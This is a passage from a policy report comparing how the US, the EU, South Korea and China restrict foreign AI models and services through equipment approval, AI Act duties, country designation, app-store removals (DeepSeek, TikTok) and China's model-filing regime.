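The FCC identifies this equipment by place of production, and applicants must certify that their device is not on the list (FCC 2026). This is much easier to administer than the car rule because manufacturers already have to apply for FCC approval before anyone may sell the device. Under the car rule, once an importer has filed a declaration, BIS has to discover a problem before it can stop the car. The FCC rule also depends on where the factory is, which can be checked against an address and shipping records, so nobody needs to examine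 the code or trace its authors.

The FCC's rule is convenient, but it isn't based on where a device's AI comes from. LexBlog (2026) explains that a device counts as foreign unless it meets the government's "Buy American" standard, which concerns where a company makes the product and its components. A robot built in Ohio from American parts could therefore pass while running a Chinese AI model, and one built in Germany would fail even if all its software came from California. To exclude AI by origin, the FCC would have to ask applicants where they got the model and, like BIS, depend on suppliers to tell the truth.

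The refusal also affects only new models. Retailers can still import and sell robots that the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep using them, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). A foreign manufacturer therefore loses its existing sales only gradually, as its approved models become outdated.

The FCC has had more trouble with software updates. In October 2025 it changed its rules in a way that effectively banned modifications to listed equipment after approval, including software changes. When the government then listed drones and routers, the ban threatened to stop manufacturers from fixing security flaws in devices Americans already owned. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* reports that the FCC then allowed updates until 2029. The FCC issued a similar waiver for robots and inverters, which runs until at least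 1 January 2029, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*.

The robots already in American homes and warehouses would become easier to hack without updates, but updates also let a foreign company keep sending new software to machines of a kind that the government now considers too dangerous to approve. An update could even replace the AI model that controls a robot without changing the result of the FCC's test, which looks at where the company built the robot.

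## Product approval: the EU AI Act and the plan to designate risky countries

The European Union controls which AI enters its market mainly by setting requirements for the product and its maker, as it does for toys and medical devices. Its 2024 AI Act holds all companies to the same requirements, whichever country they come from. In January 2026, however, the European Commission proposed a revision of another law, the Cybersecurity Act, that would let the Commission designate whole countries as risky and shut their suppliers out of critical infrastructure. By the end of November, member states had reportedly abandoned that part of the plan.

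### What a foreign provider must do

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. This includes free services if the company supplies them as part of a commercial activity, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current law.

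Article 2 also covers some systems that never enter the EU. Suppose a French bank sends loan applications to a contractor abroad, which scores them with its own AI system and sends back the results. The Act applies to the contractor because the bank uses the system's output in France. The Act's preamble narrows this to output that the foreign company intends for use in the EU.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone tools for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, and others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must show through a conformity assessment under Article 43 that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves. An independent testing organisation, called a notified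 body, takes part for some biometric systems and for products whose safety laws require it. The provider then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark to show that the product meets EU rules.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, under Article 22. The representative keeps the documents for ten years and answers the regulators' questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authorities.

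An EU company that brings in a system under a foreign provider's name is the system's importer. Article 23 requires the importer to check that the provider has done the assessment, written the technical documents, applied the CE mark and appointed a representative. If the importer has good reason to think that the system breaks the rules or that its documents are false, it must keep the system off the market.

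These checks are much lighter than those on an American car importer, which has to find out who wrote the code. An importer under the AI Act needs to know who the provider is and whether its paperwork is in order, but not where the model inside the system was trained. If the provider sells directly to customers, there is no importer to make the checks. A Singaporean firm that supplies a recruitment tool through a reseller in Madrid has an importer, but it would not have one if it sold subscriptions to Spanish employers from its own website.

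The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. That threshold is ten times the one Trager and colleagues sketched for licensing.

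Article 54 requires foreign providers of general-purpose AI models to appoint a representative too, unless the models are open-weight, have a free licence and pose no systemic risk. But the Act has no import check for models, because its definition of an importer mentions only AI systems. The Commission supervises model providers itself, through its AI Office.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let the Commission deny market access to one model at a time, through a request to the developer rather than to an intermediary.

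### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them and came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *digital ai omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The later dates in this table come from *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

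| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, though models already on the market have until August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including Article 93 |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
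| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The import checks on high-risk systems are therefore still at least a year away. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national governments that were slow to set up supervision. An international auditor assessing in mid-2026 whether European regulators could reliably enforce the high-risk rules would have had to say no for at least some countries. If one of the world's most experienced product regulators needs this long, a certification body would have to allow long transition periods or begin with very few certified countries.

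In early December 2026, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models were only four months old, too recent to show whether it would take a major foreign model off the market. Any serious use of Article 93 would probably involve an American or Chinese company, since those two countries host the leading developers. Anton Leicht, a critic of the Act, considers enforcement against such companies politically fragile. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) set out to test his arguments.

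### No credit for a good regulator

Under the EU AI Act, developers must meet the same requirements whether their country has an excellent AI regulator or none. If a government is negligent, this is fairer to its careful developers, whom jurisdictional certification would exclude. But it puts no pressure on the government, and European regulators cannot save work by relying on foreign regulators. EU data-protection law, by contrast, lets the Commission judge whether a whole country protects personal data adequately.

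Article 39 is the closest the AI Act comes to trusting a foreign authority. It allows a testing organisation established under another country's law to act as a notified body, if the EU has an agreement with that country and the organisation meets the Act's requirements or equivalent ones. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Seoul could assess a Korean company's product for sale in Europe. But it would apply the EU's rules, not Korea's, and could assess only the minority of high-risk systems that need an outside assessor. General-purpose models do not go through notified bodies.

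The EU has used mutual recognition agreements of this kind for decades, with partners including the United States, Japan and Australia. Each agreement usually covers specific sectors, so one on radio equipment does not extend to AI. Under a typical agreement, each government chooses and supervises laboratories on its own territory to test products against the other side's rules. Each side therefore trusts the other to choose competent laboratories but still sets its own safety rules.

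Drug regulators have gone further. The EU and the United States now rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted European inspections, it assessed each EU member state's inspectorate separately, finishing with Slovakia in July 2019. This is very close to certifying jurisdictions, since the FDA judges a regulator instead of checking each factory it supervises. The two sides first agreed to attempt this in 1998, and it took them 21 years even though both had experienced inspectors and similar manufacturing standards from the start.

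Recognition can also lapse for reasons unrelated to safety. Swiss medical devices used to enter the EU on nearly the same terms as EU ones. In 2021 the EU declined to update the medical device part of its agreement with Switzerland to reflect a new EU law, because the two sides had not settled a wider dispute about their relationship. Swiss manufacturers then needed representatives in the EU, although Swiss regulators were no less competent than before.

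For AI, the EU would have few foreign regulators to recognise. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction except the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public body that evaluates models lacked the power to act on its findings. The study deliberately excludes the United States and China, the two countries whose recognition would matter most.

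Access to the European market may still change what foreign companies do, but Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for its European customers, which costs little compared with building the model. The other view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost too much, so the European standard becomes the global one. The second view seems stronger for safeguards that developers build in during training. But it applies only to companies that sign the code and want to sell in Europe, and a company could also withhold its most capable model from Europeans.

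### The proposal to designate countries

*The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026) starts from the concern that a foreign government could use its companies to spy on or sabotage European infrastructure. Testing a product may not reveal that danger, because the supplier could introduce it later through an update or on its government's orders. The Commission calls this a "non-technical risk" and proposes to deal with it by looking at the supplier's country.

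Before designating a country, the Commission would have to verify that it poses a "serious and structural" risk to supply chains for information and communications technology (ICT). It would consider:

- whether the country's laws or practices make companies report software and hardware flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them
- whether courts and independent democratic controls can correct such problems
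- whether hackers controlled from the country have attacked others, and whether its government has been unable or unwilling to cooperate in stopping them
- what EU risk assessments and reports by member states or international organisations have found.

The proposal names no country. But since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within two days, which fits the first item well.

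These criteria are closer to certification than the American list of foreign adversaries is, because a government can read them and change some of the laws they cover. The Commission would also have to review its designations regularly. However, a country could repeal its reporting law and still remain on the list because of its courts or its hackers. Strict AI safety rules would not count in a country's favor.

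Designation would need the approval of a committee of member states. Its consequences would then depend on further decisions about which equipment and software to protect. The Commission, or at least three member states, could request a joint risk assessment, normally to be finished within six months. The Commission would use the results to identify "key ICT assets", such as systems whose failure could seriously disrupt supply chains, and could forbid organisations to use components from high-risk suppliers in them. The framework covers 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport, banking and health, according to *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal.

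For telecommunications networks, the Commission's proposal itself lists the key assets and bans high-risk components in them, rather than leaving this to later decisions. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months after the supplier list is published to remove any such components they already use.

A high-risk supplier is a company established in a designated country, or controlled by that country's government, companies or nationals. The Commission would map the suppliers, ask them about their ownership and publish a list. If a company did not answer in time, the Commission could conclude that it belonged on the list. This rule would give suppliers beyond Europe's reach more reason to reply. Listed companies would also lose access to EU cybersecurity certificates, and to public contracts and EU funding connected with key assets.

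A supplier could ask for an exemption by providing clear evidence that it had prevented its government from interfering. The Commission would normally have nine months to decide, could require regular outside audits, and would keep a public register of the exemptions it granted. This procedure would have given Polestar a clearer process than it had in the US, where the Commerce Department refused it without a public explanation. The Commission could still refuse on the broad ground that an exemption would harm the Union's interest.

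The penalties would fall on the European organisations that use the components. A hospital or power company that broke a ban could face a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. Inspectors could demand a machine-readable list of every component in its software, including components inside other components. The list would help expose a foreign model hidden in a domestic product, but only if vendors further up the supply chain had declared it.

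### Why member states retreated

The Dutch government told parliament in June 2026 that it was worried about the power to designate entire countries and suppliers. It cited the economic, legal and geopolitical consequences, and said the criteria were not clear enough. Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026) also reports an estimate that the law would cost Dutch businesses between €290 million and €2.2 billion in its first year. The estimate is weak evidence of the actual cost, because a Dutch–Chinese business association commissioned it and the upper figure is more than seven times the lower one.

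According to the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the chief executives of 17 European telecoms operators warned that replacing equipment could use up money they needed for new 5G and 6G networks (*Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout*, 2026). Member states also proposed making the 36-month deadline more flexible to take account of the level of risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*).

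China called the measures discriminatory at a World Trade Organization meeting in June and asked the EU to delete or substantially amend them (Global Times, *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, 2026).

In late November, Politico reported that member states had dropped the plan to designate risky countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker, could still face restrictions. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026) says that regulators would assess individual companies and consider the risks from foreign countries in broader reviews of each sector, without singling out a country. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change, arguing that refusing to name adversaries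 could weaken the EU's influence. The Parliament must agree to the text before it becomes law.

The EU already bans all airlines from 16 countries for poor oversight, but none of those countries could damage the European economy nearly as much as China could. An international certification body might make it easier to ban Chinese AI by issuing the finding that China's oversight falls short, so that no single importing state had to accuse China. But the importing states would still have to block the products, and China could retaliate against whichever was most exposed.

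### A developer with nothing in Europe

Suppose a developer in a country with no AI regulator trains a large general-purpose model and sells access to it through a website and an API. The site has a Polish version and takes payment in euros, so the developer can hardly deny that it is serving the EU market. The developer has no office, assets or representative in the EU.

The AI Act plainly applies, and the developer is breaking it by failing to appoint a representative. The AI Office could test the model over the internet and ask the developer to withdraw it. If the developer ignored the request, the Commission could fine it, but there would be nothing in Europe to seize, and foreign courts generally do not collect another government's regulatory fines.

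European data-protection authorities have already had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company with no establishment in the EU that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. When the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024, it said the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct, and that it was investigating whether the directors could be personally liable. Fines work much better on a developer that has European offices and large corporate customers to lose.

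Regulators would then have to act through an intermediary. The EU's general law on product enforcement lets authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website, but only if there is a serious risk that the authorities cannot eliminate by other means. The lack of a representative would not by itself meet that test. Regulators could also do little through the developer's customers. Someone who uses the model at home has no duties under the Act, and a company that uses it to draft emails does not have to check whether the developer has a representative.

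By contrast, a European company that builds a product on the model becomes the provider of that product. From December 2027, a Polish firm selling a recruitment tool based on the model would have to show that the tool met the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which could be difficult if the developer would not share information about the model. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, the firm would also take on the duties of the model's provider if it built the model into a product for sale in the EU even though the developer had clearly excluded the EU from the model's permitted markets. In these cases, the Act gives a company that EU regulators can reach a reason to choose a different model.

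The Commission's original Cybersecurity Act proposal would have worked better against the absent developer in one respect, because it did not depend on the developer's cooperation. If the developer's country were designated and the developer listed, the Commission could forbid power companies to use the model in their key assets, as long as the model counted as an ICT component. The fine for breaking the ban would fall on the power company. But the ban would not cover Polish households, or most businesses outside the 18 sectors. Under the member states' version, officials would have to make the case against each company separately, and they might not notice a little-known developer for a long time.

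Neither version would help if the developer's country were friendly but had no AI regulator. Such a country could have independent courts, no law on reporting software flaws and no record of hacking, and so meet none of the Commission's criteria for designation.

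## App stores: DeepSeek in Europe and South Korea, TikTok in the United States

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no office or representative in the EU when its chatbot became a worldwide success in January 2025. European regulators had little power over DeepSeek, but they had more over Apple and Google, which distributed its app. Privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany soon objected, and the app left the stores in Italy and South Korea but stayed available in Germany. The United States had already passed a law ordering app stores to refuse TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance.

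### Italy: DeepSeek withdraws its app

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* notes that an Italian consumer organisation had complained about the service. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer but replied the next day. It said it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to EU privacy law.

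Italian customers saw a message in Apple's store that the app was unavailable in their country, and one in Google's that the download was not supported. Copies already on phones still seemed to work, and people in other EU countries and Britain could download the app, according to ThePrint.

The Garante found that Italians could also still use DeepSeek's website. On 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation (Garante, press release *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It addressed the order to DeepSeek, not to Apple or Google, and DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the company had only partly obeyed and that the Garante was looking for other ways to block it.

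The Garante had banned ChatGPT in 2023 but lifted the ban within weeks, after its developer, OpenAI, changed its privacy notices and let users opt out of having their data used for training. The order against DeepSeek was still in force in January 2026 (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*). The main difference seems to have been that OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market, while DeepSeek said it had never entered it.

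### South Korea: ten weeks out of the stores

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy only in Chinese and English. The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, had to send its questions by email because the company had no representative in the country. The commission found that DeepSeek was sending personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the full text of prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance company.

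On 15 February, at the commission's recommendation, DeepSeek removed its app from Korean app stores, though existing users could still use it. Over the next two months it appointed a representative, wrote a Korean privacy policy, added an age check and let users keep their prompts out of its training data. On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. The commission published its findings on 24 April and told DeepSeek to delete the data it had already sent to Volcano Engine. DeepSeek accepted, and the app returned on 28 April. The commission planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year.

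DeepSeek was much more cooperative in Seoul than in Europe. As a possible explanation, Christakis and Raj point to the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement, including an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. South Korea was also tightening its rules on foreign companies' local representatives. They suggest that the Korean market may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European one, but this is a guess about the company's motives.

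The Korean demands were also easier to meet than Berlin's. The commission told DeepSeek what was wrong, and the company could translate a policy, delete data and cut off a supplier. The Berlin regulator objected mainly to the powers of the Chinese state, which DeepSeek could not change.

### Berlin: a notice to Apple and Google

EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), usually gives a company one lead regulator, in the country where it has its main European office. Ireland's authority leads on TikTok for this reason, according to Berlin's data protection commissioner (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2025). DeepSeek had no European office, so each country's regulator could act separately.

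On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China unlawfully, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or withdraw its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Kamp could have fined the company but decided against it (The Edge Singapore) because she had no way to enforce a fine abroad (Asianet Newsable, *Apple, Google Warned To Remove DeepSeek From App Stores In Germany*).

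Instead, on 27 June she reported the app as illegal content to the companies that run Apple's and Google's stores in Europe. She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone send such a notice to a company that hosts content. The company must examine the notice and decide what to do, but it does not have to agree. If it leaves up clearly illegal content, it can become liable, because it can no longer claim it did not know. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* called the attempt to block an app over privacy violations a novelty, since regulators normally punish such violations with fines.

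By August, Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both companies eventually refused. *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, says she would next use the stores' internal complaint procedure. If that failed, she could take the dispute to an outside settlement body, but its decisions would not bind Apple or Google either. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google*, marks the case as under investigation and lists no step after the original notice.

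### Adequacy decisions: judging a country's privacy law

The Berlin case rests partly on the GDPR's rules for sending personal data out of the EU. Companies can freely send data to a foreign country if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision for it, which is a finding that the country protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does. The Commission considers the country's laws, its authorities' access to data, and whether it has an independent and effective privacy regulator. It must review each decision at least every four years. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have adequacy decisions, but China does not.

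An adequacy decision is therefore much like the certification of a jurisdiction, although the EU makes the judgment alone and considers privacy, not AI safety. The consequences of lacking one are milder, because a company can still send data to the country if it provides "appropriate safeguards" under Article 46, often a contract in which the recipient promises to follow European standards. This lets a careful company make up for some weaknesses in its country's law, whereas Trager and colleagues' import rule would not.

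A contract cannot stop the recipient's government from demanding the data. Kamp objected that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users in China lack enforceable rights. She said DeepSeek had not shown it could protect Germans' data to the European standard.

These contracts also make losing an adequacy decision less disruptive. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the decisions for the United States in 2015 and 2020, but companies kept sending data there, many of them under standard contracts. If an AI certification body withdrew a major country's certificate, importers would probably demand a similar alternative.

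The legal basis of Berlin's complaint is disputed. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, argues that the rules on sending data abroad do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from Europeans, as DeepSeek does when someone types a prompt. He relies on guidelines from the EU's privacy regulators. If he is right, the adequacy rule applies to a Chinese company that opens a European subsidiary and sends data home, but not to one that stays in China and collects the data from there. DeepSeek would still have other duties under the GDPR, such as keeping the data secure.

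Berlin has a partial answer, because its complaint also concerns data that DeepSeek passes to other companies in China for processing on DeepSeek's behalf. Under the same guidelines, that second step can count as a transfer even if the original collection was not one.

### Should an app store decide what is illegal?

Christakis also objects to using a notice. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that a notice leaves Apple and Google to judge a complicated legal dispute. If regulators in different countries send notices, an app could be treated as illegal in one country and lawful in another without any binding decision. He would use the GDPR's ordinary powers against companies that cooperate or have a European office. For the rest, he proposes that regulators, as a last resort, send the store a binding order that could be appealed, under Article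 9 of the Digital Services Act. But Article 9 only sets conditions for such orders, so a regulator would need another law that gives it the power to issue one.

In the annual report, the commissioner defends the notice as a pragmatic way to use Europe's digital laws together against serious privacy violations. Her office had also done much of the legal work for the stores by explaining at length why it considered the app unlawful, and platforms already have to assess many kinds of notices about illegal content.

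This is a reasonable defence of trying a notice, but the result supports Christakis's preference for an order. Apple and Google could refuse without immediate penalty, whereas removing the app would have meant taking a side in an unsettled dispute and might have encouraged more such requests. A certification scheme could simplify the stores' task by publishing a list of uncertified countries and requiring stores to refuse apps from developers based there. Stores would not have to assess the foreign country's law, but would still have to find out where the developer was really based.

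### TikTok: the app stores obey, the government does not enforce

The United States imposed a binding duty on app stores with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which became law in April 2024. It gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance had not sold by then, the Act barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok for users in the United States and hosting companies from keeping it available there, but people could still legally use it.

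A store or hosting company that disobeyed faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for every American user who could access or update the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was about $850 billion. No court was likely to impose such a sum, but even a small fraction would have been a serious risk for Apple or Google.

The Act named both TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, so the stores did not need to investigate the app's origin. It also covered ByteDance's other apps, so Apple removed Gauth, an AI homework helper, and Marvel Snap, a card game developed by an American studio but published by a ByteDance subsidiary. The president can add other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but only if they let users view content made by other users, so a simple chatbot such as DeepSeek's would probably not qualify.

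TikTok argued that the Act violated the right to free speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The Court accepted that the government had a strong interest in preventing China from collecting sensitive data about so many Americans, but it stressed that its ruling was narrow, so a certification scheme could rely on the ruling only to a limited extent.

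On the evening of 18 January, TikTok stopped serving American users, and Apple and Google removed it from their American stores. The next day President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement and protect the companies from liability. TikTok restored its service after less than a day. Apple and Google waited until 13 February to return the app to their stores, after the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, had assured them in writing that they would not be penalised. They had reason to be careful, because the government has five years to sue over a violation and a later administration might do so.

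On 20 January, Trump had told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. The Act allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and backed by binding agreements. Trump did not certify this, but he kept renewing the pause through 2025. In her letters, which became public in July, Bondi also told the companies that they had not broken the law, and she gave up the government's claims against them. She argued that the Act could not override the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs.

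Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's penalties, so competitors and parents could not directly make the stores comply. The pause lasted until ByteDance completed a deal on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. A new joint venture took over TikTok's American user data and the security of its recommendation algorithm. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the Act treats a company as foreign-controlled.

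ByteDance also licenses the algorithm to the joint venture and kept parts of the American business, including advertising and e-commerce. Critics doubted that this satisfied the Act, which rules out continued cooperation over the algorithm. But under the Act the president decides whether a sale is good enough, and Trump had approved the arrangement in September 2025. The remedy was a change of ownership, and China did not have to improve its regulation.

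The TikTok case exposes a weakness in the "strong" version of certification, which depends on members' own laws. The United States had such a law, with enormous penalties, and its Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The app stores obeyed within hours, but the president suspended enforcement for a year. A certification agreement could reduce this risk by requiring members to let competitors or consumer groups sue a store that breaks the rule, though members would have to be willing to give up some control over enforcement.

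### What users can still reach

People who already have an app keep it when a store removes it. In January 2025, Apple told Americans that their ByteDance apps would stay on their devices, but that they could not update them or reinstall them once deleted. Late that month, with TikTok still missing from the stores, traffic to its internet addresses was only about 10% lower than before the shutdown, according to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. An app may eventually stop working without updates. Until then, an AI chatbot can keep improving because its model runs on the developer's servers, so DeepSeek could give someone in Rome a new model through an old copy of its app.

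New users can still go to the website, as Italians did, unless the state blocks that as well. Android owners can usually download an app directly from its developer. TikTok began offering Americans its Android app this way in February 2025, a few days before it returned to Google's store. Apple generally restricts such downloads much more on iPhones. When Apple removed the Russian social network VKontakte and the messenger Max in June 2026, Russians could no longer install them on iPhones, and their government recommended Android, according to WinFuture's *Apple sperrt russische Apps* (2026). In the EU, however, Apple has to allow rival app stores, so users could still get an app elsewhere if a state ordered only Apple and Google to remove it.

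A user may also be able to switch to a foreign store account. An Italian with a French account could probably have downloaded DeepSeek in late January 2025, although the store may ask for a local address or payment method. The American Act is meant to prevent this by covering everyone in the United States, wherever their account is registered. If a store checks location by internet address, a user can still get around the check with a VPN, which makes them appear to be elsewhere.

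Figures on DeepSeek's popularity do not show how much removal from the app stores mattered. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft estimates from January 2026 that give DeepSeek 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but only small shares in North America and Europe. They think regulators and security warnings helped keep the Western share low. Removal from the stores can explain little of it, because the app stayed available there in Germany and the United States. They also report that downloads of DeepSeek's model files from the website Hugging Face, which don't include downloads of the app, rose by 960% in the nine months after it released R1, the model that made it famous. Microsoft also found that some Chinese phones, including Huawei's, come with DeepSeek already installed, so their owners don't need an app store to get it.

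The hardest gap to close is that other apps can use the same model. Within days of DeepSeek publishing R1's weights, the American company Perplexity was offering the model in its own search product, running on servers in the United States and Europe. This could be an improvement for Berlin's purposes, since users' prompts would no longer go to China, but it would have to count as a violation under a certification scheme because the model would still come from an uncertified country.

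EU officials have considered apps of this kind, but for a different reason. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, objects to how DeepSeek's models behave rather than where they come from. In MLex's *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA’s freedom-of-expression rules* (2025), she warns that platforms could break the Digital Services Act by building in the models, because the models censor some political subjects.

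To enforce certification, Apple and Google could make every developer declare which models its app uses and where they were trained. Apple already asks AI apps in its Chinese store for proof of government approval. But a reviewer who tests an app sees only its answers, and the developer can switch models on its server the day after the store approves the app.

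## Blocking online services: China's closed market and providers' region blocks

Removing DeepSeek's app from Italian stores did not stop Italians from using its website. Stopping a remote AI service requires breaking the connection between the user and the model. The user's country can order its internet companies to block the service, or the company that runs the model can refuse the user. China blocks foreign services more thoroughly than almost any other country, and the leading American AI companies refuse customers in China, so a user there who wants ChatGPT has to get past both barriers.

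### China's network filter

Internet traffic enters and leaves mainland China through a few state-owned carriers, which filter it. Their equipment can give a false answer when a phone looks up the address of a blocked site, discard traffic to the site's known addresses, or cut an encrypted connection after reading the site's name at the start. The carriers can do all this without the foreign company's help. The equipment also checks for VPN traffic. The authorities have prosecuted people for selling VPN access without a licence, although companies can lease approved international connections.

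The filter can stop someone in Chengdu from opening ChatGPT. It is much less useful when a Chengdu company's app passes customers' questions to ChatGPT through a server in Singapore, because the customers' phones connect only to the company. China controls such companies by making them register the models they use.

### Filing every public AI service

China's rules for generative AI have been in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China (Article 2, in AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). A company that uses AI only internally is exempt. If a public service could influence opinion or mobilise people, as most chatbots could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC,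 or 国家网信办), the national internet regulator.

Much of the assessment concerns political content. Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Under the same document, companies building on someone else's model had to choose one that its developer had already filed.

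An app that just calls a filed model through an API need only register with a local office of the CAC. By the end of October 2026, developers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Every app must display the name of the model it uses and the filing number, either prominently or on its product page.

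A certification scheme could number models in the same way, but the number would only be the developer's claim about which model an app uses. An inspector would need contracts, bills or server records to check it.

App stores do some of the checking. In November 2026 Apple added a page where developers submit compliance documents for AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The page covers chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that edit voices or faces. Developers that use another company's technology may have to upload an agreement showing that they have permission. Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, and by 31 January 2027 for existing apps.

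The rules do not ban foreign models outright, but Article 20, as quoted by PwC, says that if a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, the CAC will have other authorities take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. Foreign companies usually enter the market with a Chinese partner. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones, passed the regulatory step in July 2026 after a long delay and with Alibaba's Qwen model built in, as Li (2026) reports in *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration*. Americans had been using the features since October 2024. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary made the filing, according to 林 (2026) in *苹果“Apple智能”大模型完成国内备案 接入千问和AI能力*.

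Like the EU's AI Act, these rules don't treat a developer more favorably for having a good regulator at home. A certification scheme could keep the filing system but change the test, refusing a filing number to any model from an uncertified country.

### What the Chinese system needs, and what it costs

Few importing states could copy this quickly. China had been filtering internet traffic for two decades before ChatGPT. It also has state-owned carriers, a regulator with local offices that can process hundreds of filings, and courts that are unlikely to overrule the regulator. Its own developers offer good substitutes, so businesses could manage without American models. A small country with no AI industry would give up much more by blocking a leading foreign service.

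The filter also harms people who have no interest in AI. Research by Margaret Roberts, cited in Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that it slows China's internet. The same equipment blocks foreign newspapers and social networks, and a government that built it to keep out unsafe AI could later use it against its critics.

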